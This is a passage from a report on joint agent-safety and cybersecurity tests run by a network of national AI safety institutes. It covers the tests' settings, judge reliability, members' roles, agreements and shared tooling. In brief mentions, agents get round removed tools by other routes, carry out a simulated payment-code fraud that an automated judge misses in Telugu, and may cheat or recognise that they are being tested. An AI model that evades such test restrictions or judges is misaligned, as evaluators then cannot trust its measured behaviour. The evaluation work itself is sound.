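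A judge's accuracy also depended on which agent it was judging. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, Model C's judgments differed from people's about 20% of the time when it judged Model A and 40% when it judged Model B, whose answers were often incomplete or ambiguous.

Some of the errors came from the judges' prompt. At first it listed only ways to fail, so the judges flagged failures in runs that had gone well. The members rewrote it to define passes too. The prompt also required the judges to work out which of the three situations a task belonged to, though the testers already knew. France tried a version that replaced that question with one about whether the tools had worked.

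### How settings changed the cybersecurity results

The British, Australian and EU teams wanted to know how much an agent's score depends on how testers set it up. They ran two open-weight models, E and F, on hacking exercises in which the agent must find hidden text in a practice system. The exercises came from Cybench, which the second test had also used, and from Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones.

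The standard setup allowed ten attempts per exercise and up to 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It used a *temperature* of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect on measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F's changed little |
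| Number of attempts | From 1 to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tool | Slightly lower scores; up to 120 times as many tokens |
| Prompt | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |

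A statistical analysis of all the runs found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E's success rate was about 67% on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench, so an agent's success rate means very little without the name of the benchmark. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E.

At higher temperatures, Model E tried many more distinct actions (142% more on Intercode) but solved fewer exercises. Model F was probably steadier because its other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. The published conclusions, including UK AISI's summary, swap the two models' letters and attribute the decline to Model F, but the detailed results consistently show it in Model E.

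The result of a single attempt again depended partly on luck. On 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and Model E did the same on 39. An agent with a 20% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate measures how reliable the agent is, but the chance of at least one success may be a better guide to the danger if an attacker can keep trying.

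Doubling the token limit barely helped Model E, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The transcripts show that it wasted tokens by repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, usually long before it reached the limit. Two agents with similar scores can therefore fail for different reasons, which testers can discover only by reading the transcripts.

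Removing a tool barely changed the scores because the agents found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. The teams suggested blocking these workarounds in future tests.

Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores too. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one exercise, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Most of the affected exercises could still be solved in other ways, so a more capable agent might have succeeded. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every exercise can be solved, and considering whether to exclude results from exercises where agents keep failing because of faults.

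### What later research supports or changes

Later cybersecurity research has made the finding about token limits out of date. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On UK AISI's own set of hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. The joint test's advice to set the limit past the point where extra tokens stop helping is still sound, but 2.5 million is no longer a safe default. Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might need more.

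The scores are now out of date. UK AISI reports that by 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the British set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks was rated at 12 hours.

Research on multilingual agents suggests a more consistent language gap than the joint test did. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 tasks from four benchmarks into 11 languages and ran each agent three times per language. Agents tended to perform worse and be less secure outside English, and the decline was larger when more of their input was translated. The researchers translated only the users' instructions and left the tools in English, which avoids many of the faults in the joint test and is probably closer to how most companies use agents today.

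In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta tested seven newer agents in ten languages besides English. Every agent's task completion rate was lower outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. The researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to scoring errors. The joint test's members were therefore right to worry about translation, though it doesn't explain most of the gap.

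Caciolai and colleagues measured task completion rather than safety. When working in languages other than English, the agents looked up more information and made fewer changes than in English. In a test for data leaks, an agent that does less could easily be mistaken for a careful one, a problem Canada's team described for Farsi.

The same study is more encouraging about automated judges. The researchers compared their judge with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the cases the judge had to decide, it scored between 0.89 and 0.97 in every language. Mandarin tied with English for the best result, though it had some of the worst disagreement in the joint test. The judge had a much easier job because it compared each action with a known correct one, while the joint test's judges had to decide whether an action was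 harmful. This suggests that vague criteria caused at least some of the joint test's disagreement.

In June 2026, Baek and colleagues, from the Singaporean and Korean institutes, tried to fix this in a follow-up on data leaks. They gave three agents 12 routine office and customer service tasks, with no attacker involved, and wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. For example, they asked whether an agent had disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, in an email, rather than whether it had disclosed "sensitive information". None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe on every task, and they often mishandled data in tasks they completed successfully.

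They also changed how to score an agent that fails early. If it never sends the email, the criterion about the email's contents becomes "NA" and doesn't count towards its safety score. But if an agent fails so early that only 4 of 20 safety criteria apply, it can score 100% by meeting those 4, though nobody has seen how it would behave in the other 16 cases. Baek and colleagues therefore also track how many criteria were "NA".

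The Network, now called NAAIMES, has not yet turned these lessons into common rules for testing agents. Its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, does not cover agents and refers evaluators to guides by other organisations, although members plan to cover agents next.

As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had identified no fourth joint test, and UK AISI mentioned no plan for one after the Seoul meeting. The Singaporean and Korean follow-up involved only two members, so it doesn't count as a test by the Network, although it is the most direct continuation of the third test's work.

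## Who designed, ran and checked the joint tests

Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three of the Network's joint tests and ran models in each. Some other members reran parts of a test on their own computers, while others mainly translated prompts and marked answers that another institute had collected. An institute that only marks answers may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out.

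In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Sumaya Nur Adan of the University of Oxford and six colleagues recorded what each member did in each test. They worked from public documents, mostly the members' own reports. Several of their entries appear to differ from those reports, and one of the differences affects their argument.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

*Design authority* is control over what to test, which tasks to use and how to score them. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. A team can have one without the other. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura in six African languages. But it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI, so either company could have cut off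 access to its models.

Adan and colleagues also distinguish two levels of design authority. An institute with *framework authority* sets the rules, including what counts as harm, while one with *content authority* adds tasks or a language under rules somebody else has set.

In the second joint test, a model gave details that would help somebody make fake-news videos of a public figure, along with a warning not to do so. Under the annotation guide, which Singapore had written, this answer was acceptable. Canada's Cantonese reviewer thought the rule was questionable but followed it, according to the full report on the language part, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The Canadian team also found that some prompts about copyright made no sense under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, has been out of copyright there since 2016, so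 a model need not refuse to copy it.

Adan and colleagues ask four questions about any evaluation:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources?
- **Access:** on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it suit the places where people will use the model?
- **Independence:** can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone else's approval?

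### What each member did

The study has 29 records, one per member for each test, with ten members in each of the first two tests and nine in the third. Seven records from the pilot are blank because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote only that other members had given "input", without naming them. The table gives the study's totals. "Ran models" includes repeating part of a test or trying a variation. "Designed" means a member led a test or contributed something new to it, such as tasks or a way of scoring.

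| Member | Tests with a known role | Led | Ran models | Designed | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Ran the second test in all ten languages |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Ran the hacking tests in the second test |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ran the pilot's 14-language benchmark |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Co-led the language part of the second test |
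| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Repeated the second test in Mandarin |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Supplied a hacking benchmark |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Tried six more models as agents |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ran hacking exercises in the third test |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Translated and analysed Farsi |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrote ten fraud tasks |

Adan and colleagues emphasise that the leaders of every test also ran the models. According to their records, the number of members doing this work grew from three in the pilot to four in the second test and six in the third.

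Members that ran models could study their own questions. In the third test, Korea ran one of the two main agents five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no clear effect on safety. It also compared six other models and found that larger ones generally passed more tasks. Only the automated judges scored these runs, so the results are less certain than those people checked. Seah and colleagues report that France tried its own version of the judges' prompt in a complete run on a model it hosted.

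Australia had 14 of the 70 named contributors to the third test, more than any other member, but led neither of its two parts, so the number of contributors is a poor guide to who was in charge.

### Where the original reports differ from the study

The study records no model runs by Canada, although Canada's team ran the Granite Guardian filter on its Farsi and Telugu prompts in the third test. This small extra test didn't involve running the agents, but the study counts a member's own variations as running models, so Canada's test seems to qualify. If so, Kenya is the only one of the ten members with no documented model run in any test. The study also lists only Farsi as Canada's language in the third test, but Canada contributed the Telugu analysis too.

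The entry for the EU is also doubtful. Adan and colleagues use the EU's AI Office as their example of an institute that runs tests designed by others. But Seah and colleagues write that the British, Australian and EU teams ran the same hacking exercises and that each then varied different settings. Adan and colleagues count such variations as design work. If the EU team chose which settings to vary, their study has no example left of an institute that ran tests without designing any part of them.

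*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is on an Australian government website and lists Japan, Singapore and Britain as leaders of the third test. The full report lists only Singapore and Britain, which led one part each. The Australian Department of Industry's page about the second test has a very similar sentence, which is correct there, so somebody may have reused it.

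### Who checked the answers

Each national team marked answers in one to three languages. In the third test, Singapore marked the English answers and teams from Australia, Japan and Korea checked its work. Few other languages had as much checking. In the second test, one person evaluated the Farsi answers.

These reviewers' labels overrode the automated judges' in the published safety rates, so Kenya's team made the final decision on most Kiswahili answers, within the rules of Singapore's guide. Adan and colleagues class this reviewing as language work and don't count it towards a member's design total. That is reasonable for a study of who sets the rules, but it understates how much the results depended on the reviewers.

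Even the leaders took most of the tests from other organisations. Of the 699 English prompts in the language part of the second test, 400 came from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, 251 from a dataset that Meta had developed, and 48 from a Japanese research institute. Singapore chose how to apply these examples of harm and how to score the answers.

### How Kenya's role grew

Kenya has no recorded role in the pilot. For the second test, a Kenyan team marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the third, the team wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. It also translated the full set of tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse transcripts from the cybersecurity part.

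Kenya's ten tasks were a small share of the 156 in each language, but about one in eight of those on fraud. The full report shows that Kenya wrote its tasks for this test, while France's 13 came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. UK AISI's summary of the test and Adan and colleagues both credit the two countries with new tasks.

In one of Kenya's tasks, the agent had to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code to dial on a phone. Singapore ran the task with both agents, and Canada's team prepared the Telugu version. According to the human reviewers, both agents carried out the fraud in full, in English and in Telugu. One automated judge flagged the fraud in English but passed the Telugu version. Kenya's task helped expose this weakness in the judge, but Kenya had no documented way to try a different judge or repeat the task with a newer agent.

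Some of the Kenyan tasks mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and M-Pesa, its mobile-money service. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced these with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service, because the same fraud could happen in India.

It is less clear what kind of organisation did this work. Adan and colleagues state that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. They cite no document for the mandate, and other descriptions of Kenya's AI policy mention no testing institute. The same four Kenyans are credited in the reports on the second and third tests, which gives some support to the claim of a permanent team. Four people can write and mark tasks, but they would be stretched if they also had to run them.

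### The American absence from the third test

The United States helped lead the pilot. For the second test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed it among the members that gave "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity part, but the full report on the language part doesn't list it as a participant. The United States had no role in the third test.

None of the reports explains this. A change of policy is a plausible reason, since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, between the pilot and the publication of the second test. The American institute may also have had other work it considered more urgent.

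The United States contributed indirectly to the third test. CAISI had built the version of the hacking benchmark Cybench that the teams used, along with the accompanying agents. The study omits this contribution because it records only the roles of members that took part.

CAISI has also continued to test models with at least one partner. In 2026, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Only these two members took part, so the other eight gained no experience from it. But the assessment suggests that the United States is more likely to prefer working with Britain alone than to be retreating from joint testing in general.

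### Does taking part make an institute independent?

Adan and colleagues argue that joining a test doesn't by itself enable an institute to evaluate models independently. By independence they mean that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without pressure from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so.

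The argument began with twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's parts in the second and third joint tests. The most independent teams controlled both the design and the resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda, for example, used a grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time. By contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The Barcelona team needed only one ordinary graphics card, so hardware costs can't explain why the analysis was done in Spain.

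Adan and colleagues call projects like the Barcelona study "extractive collaboration", and they apply the term to Kenya's part in both the second and third tests. It seems too harsh for the third. Kenya chose which frauds to test, wrote its own section of the report and shared the credit, while the African hospitals in the Barcelona study mainly supplied data. Adan and colleagues themselves rate Kenya's design authority in the third test as partial and its independence as "minimal", compared with "none" in the second.

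Adan and colleagues' central finding is that control over design alone never gave a team more than "partial" independence. They acknowledge that their definitions partly create the link between independence and infrastructure, but the definitions may create almost all of it. They define partial independence as control over design and publication with infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. A team that designs its own tests but relies on a company's servers will therefore get this rating however freely it works. The cases usefully describe who controlled what, but they add little evidence that lacking infrastructure makes evaluators less free.

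The study also applies a looser standard to the institutes than to the African projects. It rated African teams that relied on a company's free credits as having at most partial control, because the company could withdraw the credits. For the institutes, it considered whether and how they ran models. One of the two main agents in the third test was a closed model, so Singapore needed a company's permission to use it. Singapore's control was therefore incomplete by the standard used for the African projects.

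Adan and colleagues compared the institutes partly to see whether a lack of resources explained Kenya's position. Their main evidence against this is Canada, a rich country that also appeared to have run no models. Canada's use of the model Granite Guardian weakens this evidence. France is a better example. In the second test, its benchmark accounted for nearly all the hacking attempts, but Britain ran them, much as another institute ran the tasks Kenya supplied in the third test. Five months later, France published results from its own run.

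France may have agreed to let Britain do the work, and Kenya could have made the same choice. Having one team run everything is efficient and makes scores easier to compare. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues accept both points and plan to interview participants about how members divided the work. Until they do, nobody outside the Network can tell whether Kenya asked to run models or whether anyone offered it the chance.

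Adan and colleagues also point to the automated judges, which did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the third test. They suggest that the judges failed most often in the languages of participants with the least control, though they don't claim that one caused the other. Hindi doesn't fit this pattern, because Singapore handled it and also ran the test. The second test doesn't fit either, because its judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, the language of a co-leader, and Kiswahili was among the languages where it agreed with them most. How much work goes into checking a judge in each language probably matters more than who runs the test.

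The study may also underestimate what Kenya could do after the second test. It finds no right for Kenya to repeat that test, but the members put the prompts and scoring measures online for anyone to use, and both models were open-weight. With enough computing power, Kenya could have rerun much of the test without asking anyone. An exact repeat would have been harder because the report doesn't name the model that was used as the judge.

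Despite these objections, a narrower version of the argument holds. Kenya has shown that it can write useful tasks and mark answers in a language few other members know, but not yet that it can run an evaluation from start to finish. Taking part in two joint tests did not require it to do so.

### Conditions for better joint tests

Adan and colleagues turn their questions into conditions that outsiders could check after any joint test. They apply them to Kenya's part in the third:

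| Area | Condition | Kenya in the third test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Each participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but didn't set the scoring |
| Infrastructure | Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met: Singapore ran the tasks |
| Access | Participants have written terms that last several years | Not shown: no published terms |
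| Adequacy | Tasks reflect local risks, and judges are reliable in each language | Partly met: local tasks, but unreliable judges in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: shared authorship, but no documented right to reuse |

Written terms and a right to reuse the material would take very little effort and would settle some questions the study had to leave open, such as how long Kenya's access lasted.

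If each of the nine institutes set its own scoring rules, readers would struggle to tell whether a difference between two languages came from the model or the scoring. The pilot had already shown how much small differences in method can change a score.

The second test's arrangement seems a reasonable compromise. Singapore ran the whole language part under common rules, and Japan and Australia repeated it in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This gives participants practice at running a test and lets the leader check its own results. Kenya could do the same with the Kiswahili tasks, or just the ten it wrote.

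Direct access is easiest to arrange with open-weight models. With a closed model, the leader can share its tasks and perhaps its computing budget, but the developer decides who gets an account. The study's condition would then be met only if the developer gave every participant an account, including those from countries it has little commercial reason to please.

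## What the institutes share: agreements, tools and common guidance

No new joint test has appeared since July 2025, so most cooperation among the institutes now takes other forms. Governments sign bilateral agreements, institutes publish their testing software, and the Network writes guidance. Anyone can download the software and the guidance. In the agreements, governments promise to share more sensitive things, such as risk reports and access to models, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a partner has received them.

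### Agreements between two governments

The fullest recent agreement is between Britain and Canada, which renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information about AI risks, and hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and evaluation methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. British and Canadian teams have worked on the same joint tests, but the announcement mentions no evaluation that the two institutes ran as a pair in the partnership's first two years.

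The most useful provision may be the one that lets the two governments send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. If the British institute found that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, British officials could send Canada the details through existing channels for secret material, which have settled rules on who may read it. Six of the Network's ten members, including Singapore and Kenya, don't belong to Five Eyes and would have to hear about it some other way.

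| Partners | Date | What they agreed to do | Joint work on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | 2024 | Test models together, share research and model access, transfer staff | The pilot, with Singapore; an assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 |
| UK and Singapore | November 2024 | Joint research, shared information, common testing frameworks and standards | Leading roles in all three joint tests |
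| UK and US governments | September 2025 | Work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models, exchange staff | The US suspended the wider deal in December 2025 |
| UK and Australia | May 2026 | Share information and testing practice, do joint research, support the Network | Not stated since signing |
| UK and Canada | October 2026 | As described above | Not stated since the renewal |

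Cooperation between Singapore and the United Kingdom has produced the most. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists the agreement's aims, which include developing safety tests jointly and setting up frameworks for sharing information and handling intellectual property. The intellectual property framework matters because two institutes that write a test together need to know who may publish it. The British and Singaporean institutes were already running the pilot when ministers signed the agreement on 6 November 2024, so the agreement may not deserve much credit for the joint tests.

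UK AISI announced that its 2024 agreement with the US institute covered joint testing and shared access to models. In September 2025 the two governments included their institutes in a much larger technology deal that also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal.

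That last condition soon caused trouble. The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025, and British officials said the Americans had been seeking concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Talks resumed in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the revival was still only partial in late October. The governments had not resolved their disagreements over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and a plan to exchange AI testers had become tied to the tax dispute.

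The institutes kept working together anyway. They assessed Kimi K3 in 2026 and wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the Network's guidance recommends. The memorandum leaves existing agreements unaffected, so the 2024 agreement may still apply. That agreement promised shared access to models, but in September 2026 the White House still asked developers to keep new models from the British institute. Technical staff can apparently keep cooperating during a trade dispute, but access to models depends on people much more senior than them.

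Australia signed its agreement with Britain before its own institute was running. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries will share expertise on testing, which is probably most useful to an institute that is still hiring. Australia has also recruited former staff of the British institute without any exchange scheme.

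Britain has also made agreements outside the Network. UK AISI published a joint statement with Germany on 30 June 2026. In November the British government signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers computing power and defence. Britain is a party to every agreement described here, though other members may have agreements with each other.

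### Shared software

The British institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Members all used it for part of the second joint test and found that common software makes it easier for institutes to compare results.

A tester using Inspect supplies a set of questions, a procedure for answering them and a way of scoring the answers. In the example of 500 scam requests, the procedure might be to send each request once, and the scorer might be an automated judge that looks for refusals. Inspect sends the requests to the model and records everything in a log that another institute can open. To repeat the test on a newer model, the tester changes the model's name and runs it again.

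UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation lists ready-made parts for multi-turn conversations, tool use and automated judging, and other programmers can add their own. According to UK AISI, the software also includes more than 200 evaluations that testers can run on any model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

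In June 2026, UK AISI followed its Inspect software with the Engineering Playbook, which sets out the methods and working practices its staff developed while testing frontier models. UK AISI describes the release as "parts of" what its researchers use, so it has kept some of the material back.

Moonshot, the Singaporean software from the second joint test, does a similar job to Inspect. NAAIMES recommends both for sending prompts to models, handling errors and keeping logs, and notes that both come with many public benchmarks.

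An institute that uses free testing software still needs model access, computing power and people who notice when a score looks wrong. Public benchmarks are also the most likely to have been included in a model's training data, accidentally or deliberately.

Sharing software also benefits the country that developed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if Inspect became the industry standard, the British institute would have a lasting influence on how the field develops, and British testing companies would have an advantage because their staff would already know the tool.

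Sharing software can also hide errors. In the pilot, a mismatch between the American and Singaporean scores exposed faulty settings. If both teams had used those settings, both scores would have been too low, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Institutes that share software should probably still repeat an occasional test with different software.

### Common guidance on running an evaluation

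After the San Diego meeting, members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in February 2026. Some points, such as having a clear objective, are uncontroversial, but others are more demanding for evaluators. According to UK AISI, members agreed to describe each evaluation separately, including how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and to state how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently across them, as the joint tests had found.

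They couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, what evaluators with little money should do first, or how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. They also did not settle how much to publish about a test of dangerous abilities.

In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would publish best practice at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). This promise was kept on time. The Network's document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. Suppose an institute wants to compare two models' ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Following the guidance, its staff would:

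1. write down why they are running the test, what exactly they mean by the ability, and what they are leaving out;
2. survey public benchmarks, read some of the questions, and reject any that are too easy to separate the best models or whose answers the models may have seen in training;
3. score both models by the same rules, but decide whether each may have its own prompt, which is fairer if the aim is to find the most that each can do;
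4. improve the prompts and settings on one set of questions and keep another set for the final score;
5. start with a small run to catch bugs, then run the full test with several attempts per question;
6. save the complete logs of the model and the judge, with the model version, the provider and every setting;
7. read transcripts, especially of failures, for signs that the model misunderstood, cheated or recognised the test;
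8. report the results with a margin of error.

NAAIMES calls mixing the two sets of questions in step 4 one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For example, suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If testers try 20 prompts and report the best score, that score will average about 59%, although the model's real rate is 50%. The extra nine points are luck and would disappear on new questions.

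As a starting point, the guidance suggests looking closely at two to five questions, using 70–80% of the set for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on only part of the set makes the result less precise. With a benchmark of 500 questions, the final score might come from about 120, and a score near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points if all 500 were used. The guidance therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and testers with a very large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.

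Step 7 matters even when the code is sound, because a company that hosts a model may run a compressed version to save money or allow shorter inputs than the developer does. Testers can then get a poor score from a good model. The guidance advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

The glossary also recommends *preregistration*, in which testers agree on the experiments and draft the report before they get the model. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Adding it to the main procedure would be sensible, particularly for an institute whose government cares how the results look.

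Evaluators who follow all of this guidance can produce a reliable score but may not know whether it is cause for concern, because the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. A shared approach to interpreting tests was one of the Network's aims in 2024. The guidance also doesn't explain how to build a new test, measure how much a model helps a person do harm, or find out how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous. It twice acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators with few resources can skip.

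The document builds mainly on an American draft guide from NIST and refers to it throughout. It also uses British guidance on getting the best performance from a model and a Singaporean starter kit on choosing metrics and judges. NIST had already said that February's agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

### Company secrets, dangerous questions and security findings

Institutes can easily share advice on averages and logs, but sharing what they learn about a particular model is harder. A developer that gives an institute an unreleased model reveals the model's capabilities and weaknesses. If the institute shared this information and it reached a competitor, the developer could refuse to supply its next model.

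Institutes already keep some test questions secret. Their methods can be just as sensitive, because a technique that draws out an AI model's hidden abilities would also work for a criminal. But secret tests are hard for others to check, and the members agreed in February that evaluations should "in principle" be repeatable.

Findings can be sensitive even if the questions aren't. If testers learn that a model can find a new flaw in a widely used operating system, other governments need to know so that they can protect themselves, but attackers who learn of it will know where to look. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of nine partner institutes had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%.

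### A proposal for what Britain and America should share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests a way to sort this information. For material that would be useful to share, she asks whether it contains company secrets, and whether a leak would help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share it with the whole Network. A clear yes to either is a reason to withhold it, and uncertain cases need individual decisions.

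| Thurnherr's category | What it includes | Her advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, testing software, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model parameters, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

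She argues that sharing is in Britain's and America's own interest. Like CSIS, she expects common standards to spare companies from conflicting demands, and she adds that they would give developers less reason to move somewhere with weak rules. Openness would earn the two governments trust they might need later. Better-informed institutes elsewhere could also take on some of the research, which would help because even the largest institutes have limited staff.

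She sees risks in sharing besides leaks. Preparing information for others takes time, and an institute that has shared a strategy widely may find that strategy harder to change. Too much sharing could also produce a "monoculture" in which everyone uses the same methods and nobody checks them independently.

The institutes' practice since then looks much like her scheme. They publish software and general guidance, and Britain and Canada plan to use intelligence channels for sensitive reports. The British institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in simulated cyberattacks fits less well. By Thurnherr's categories, results from before a public release need the most protection, but the institute published these when Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. However, the institute could describe how capable the model was without explaining how to carry out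 an attack, and Anthropic had already publicised the model's hacking skills. The amount of detail, and whether the developer objects, may matter more than the release date. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that some results within each will be far more sensitive than others.

Events have also weakened her assumption that Britain and the United States both held information others lacked, an advantage she warned might not last. In September 2026 the White House put Britain among those without such information, at least for a few weeks.

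The scheme's main drawback is that the institutes with the fewest other sources of information would get the least urgent part of it. Thurnherr answers that tools and standards help these institutes build their own capacity. That is true over several years, but tools and standards won't help a government that needs to protect its banks from a model due out next month.

### American interests and the middle powers

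In February 2026 NIST explained why the United States takes part in the Network, writing that CAISI would continue to advocate for "U.S. interests" and for methods that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". The guidance serves both aims, because if other countries test models with methods based on a NIST draft, American companies face fewer surprises abroad and everyone gets a decent method.

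Good measurement and American interests are harder to reconcile when the result is bad news. If careful testing found that an American model was easy to misuse, some officials might think that telling other governments would not serve American interests. The reported order to CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing findings on frontier models suggests that this conflict is real.

Several writers want the other members to rely more on one another. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, addresses "middle powers", countries with some influence but without the AI industry of the United States or China. Its starting point is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations. The US government and the British institute also had access, but most governments did not.

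Chatham House says these governments can either align with a superpower, offering it data or energy in return for access, or coordinate with one another. It prefers coordination, and wants to strengthen the Network so that members can share information about threats and support rapid response teams across borders. It also suggests that countries negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies need their trust as customers. Its only comment on American membership is that "on paper, the US is part of this network".

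Britain temporarily lost access to new models in September despite being one of the United States' closest allies, which supports the case against relying on alignment with a superpower. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can keep some real choice over technology by working together, though none can match either superpower alone. Kendall had already named France, Germany and Canada as partners in April, and in October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance this kind of cooperation.

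However, a crisis role would change the Network a great deal. Researchers who meet a few times a year to compare methods aren't set up to respond overnight to an attack on hospitals. They would need staff on call, security clearances and authority to act. National cyber agencies already have much of this, and Chatham House wants to draw on their connections too. It would probably work better if those agencies handled the emergency and the institutes told them what a model can do.

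The middle powers also can't share information that none of them has. Britain could tell others about Mythos because an American company had let the British institute test the model. Without such access, the group could still pool results on open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, but would learn about the strongest closed models later.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain should use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, but argues that this requires both the United States and China. Both are in the G20, but only the United States is in the Network. Singapore and Kenya are in the Network but aren't G20 members, and Kenya is represented at the G20 only through the African Union.

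## What smaller and newer institutes can contribute

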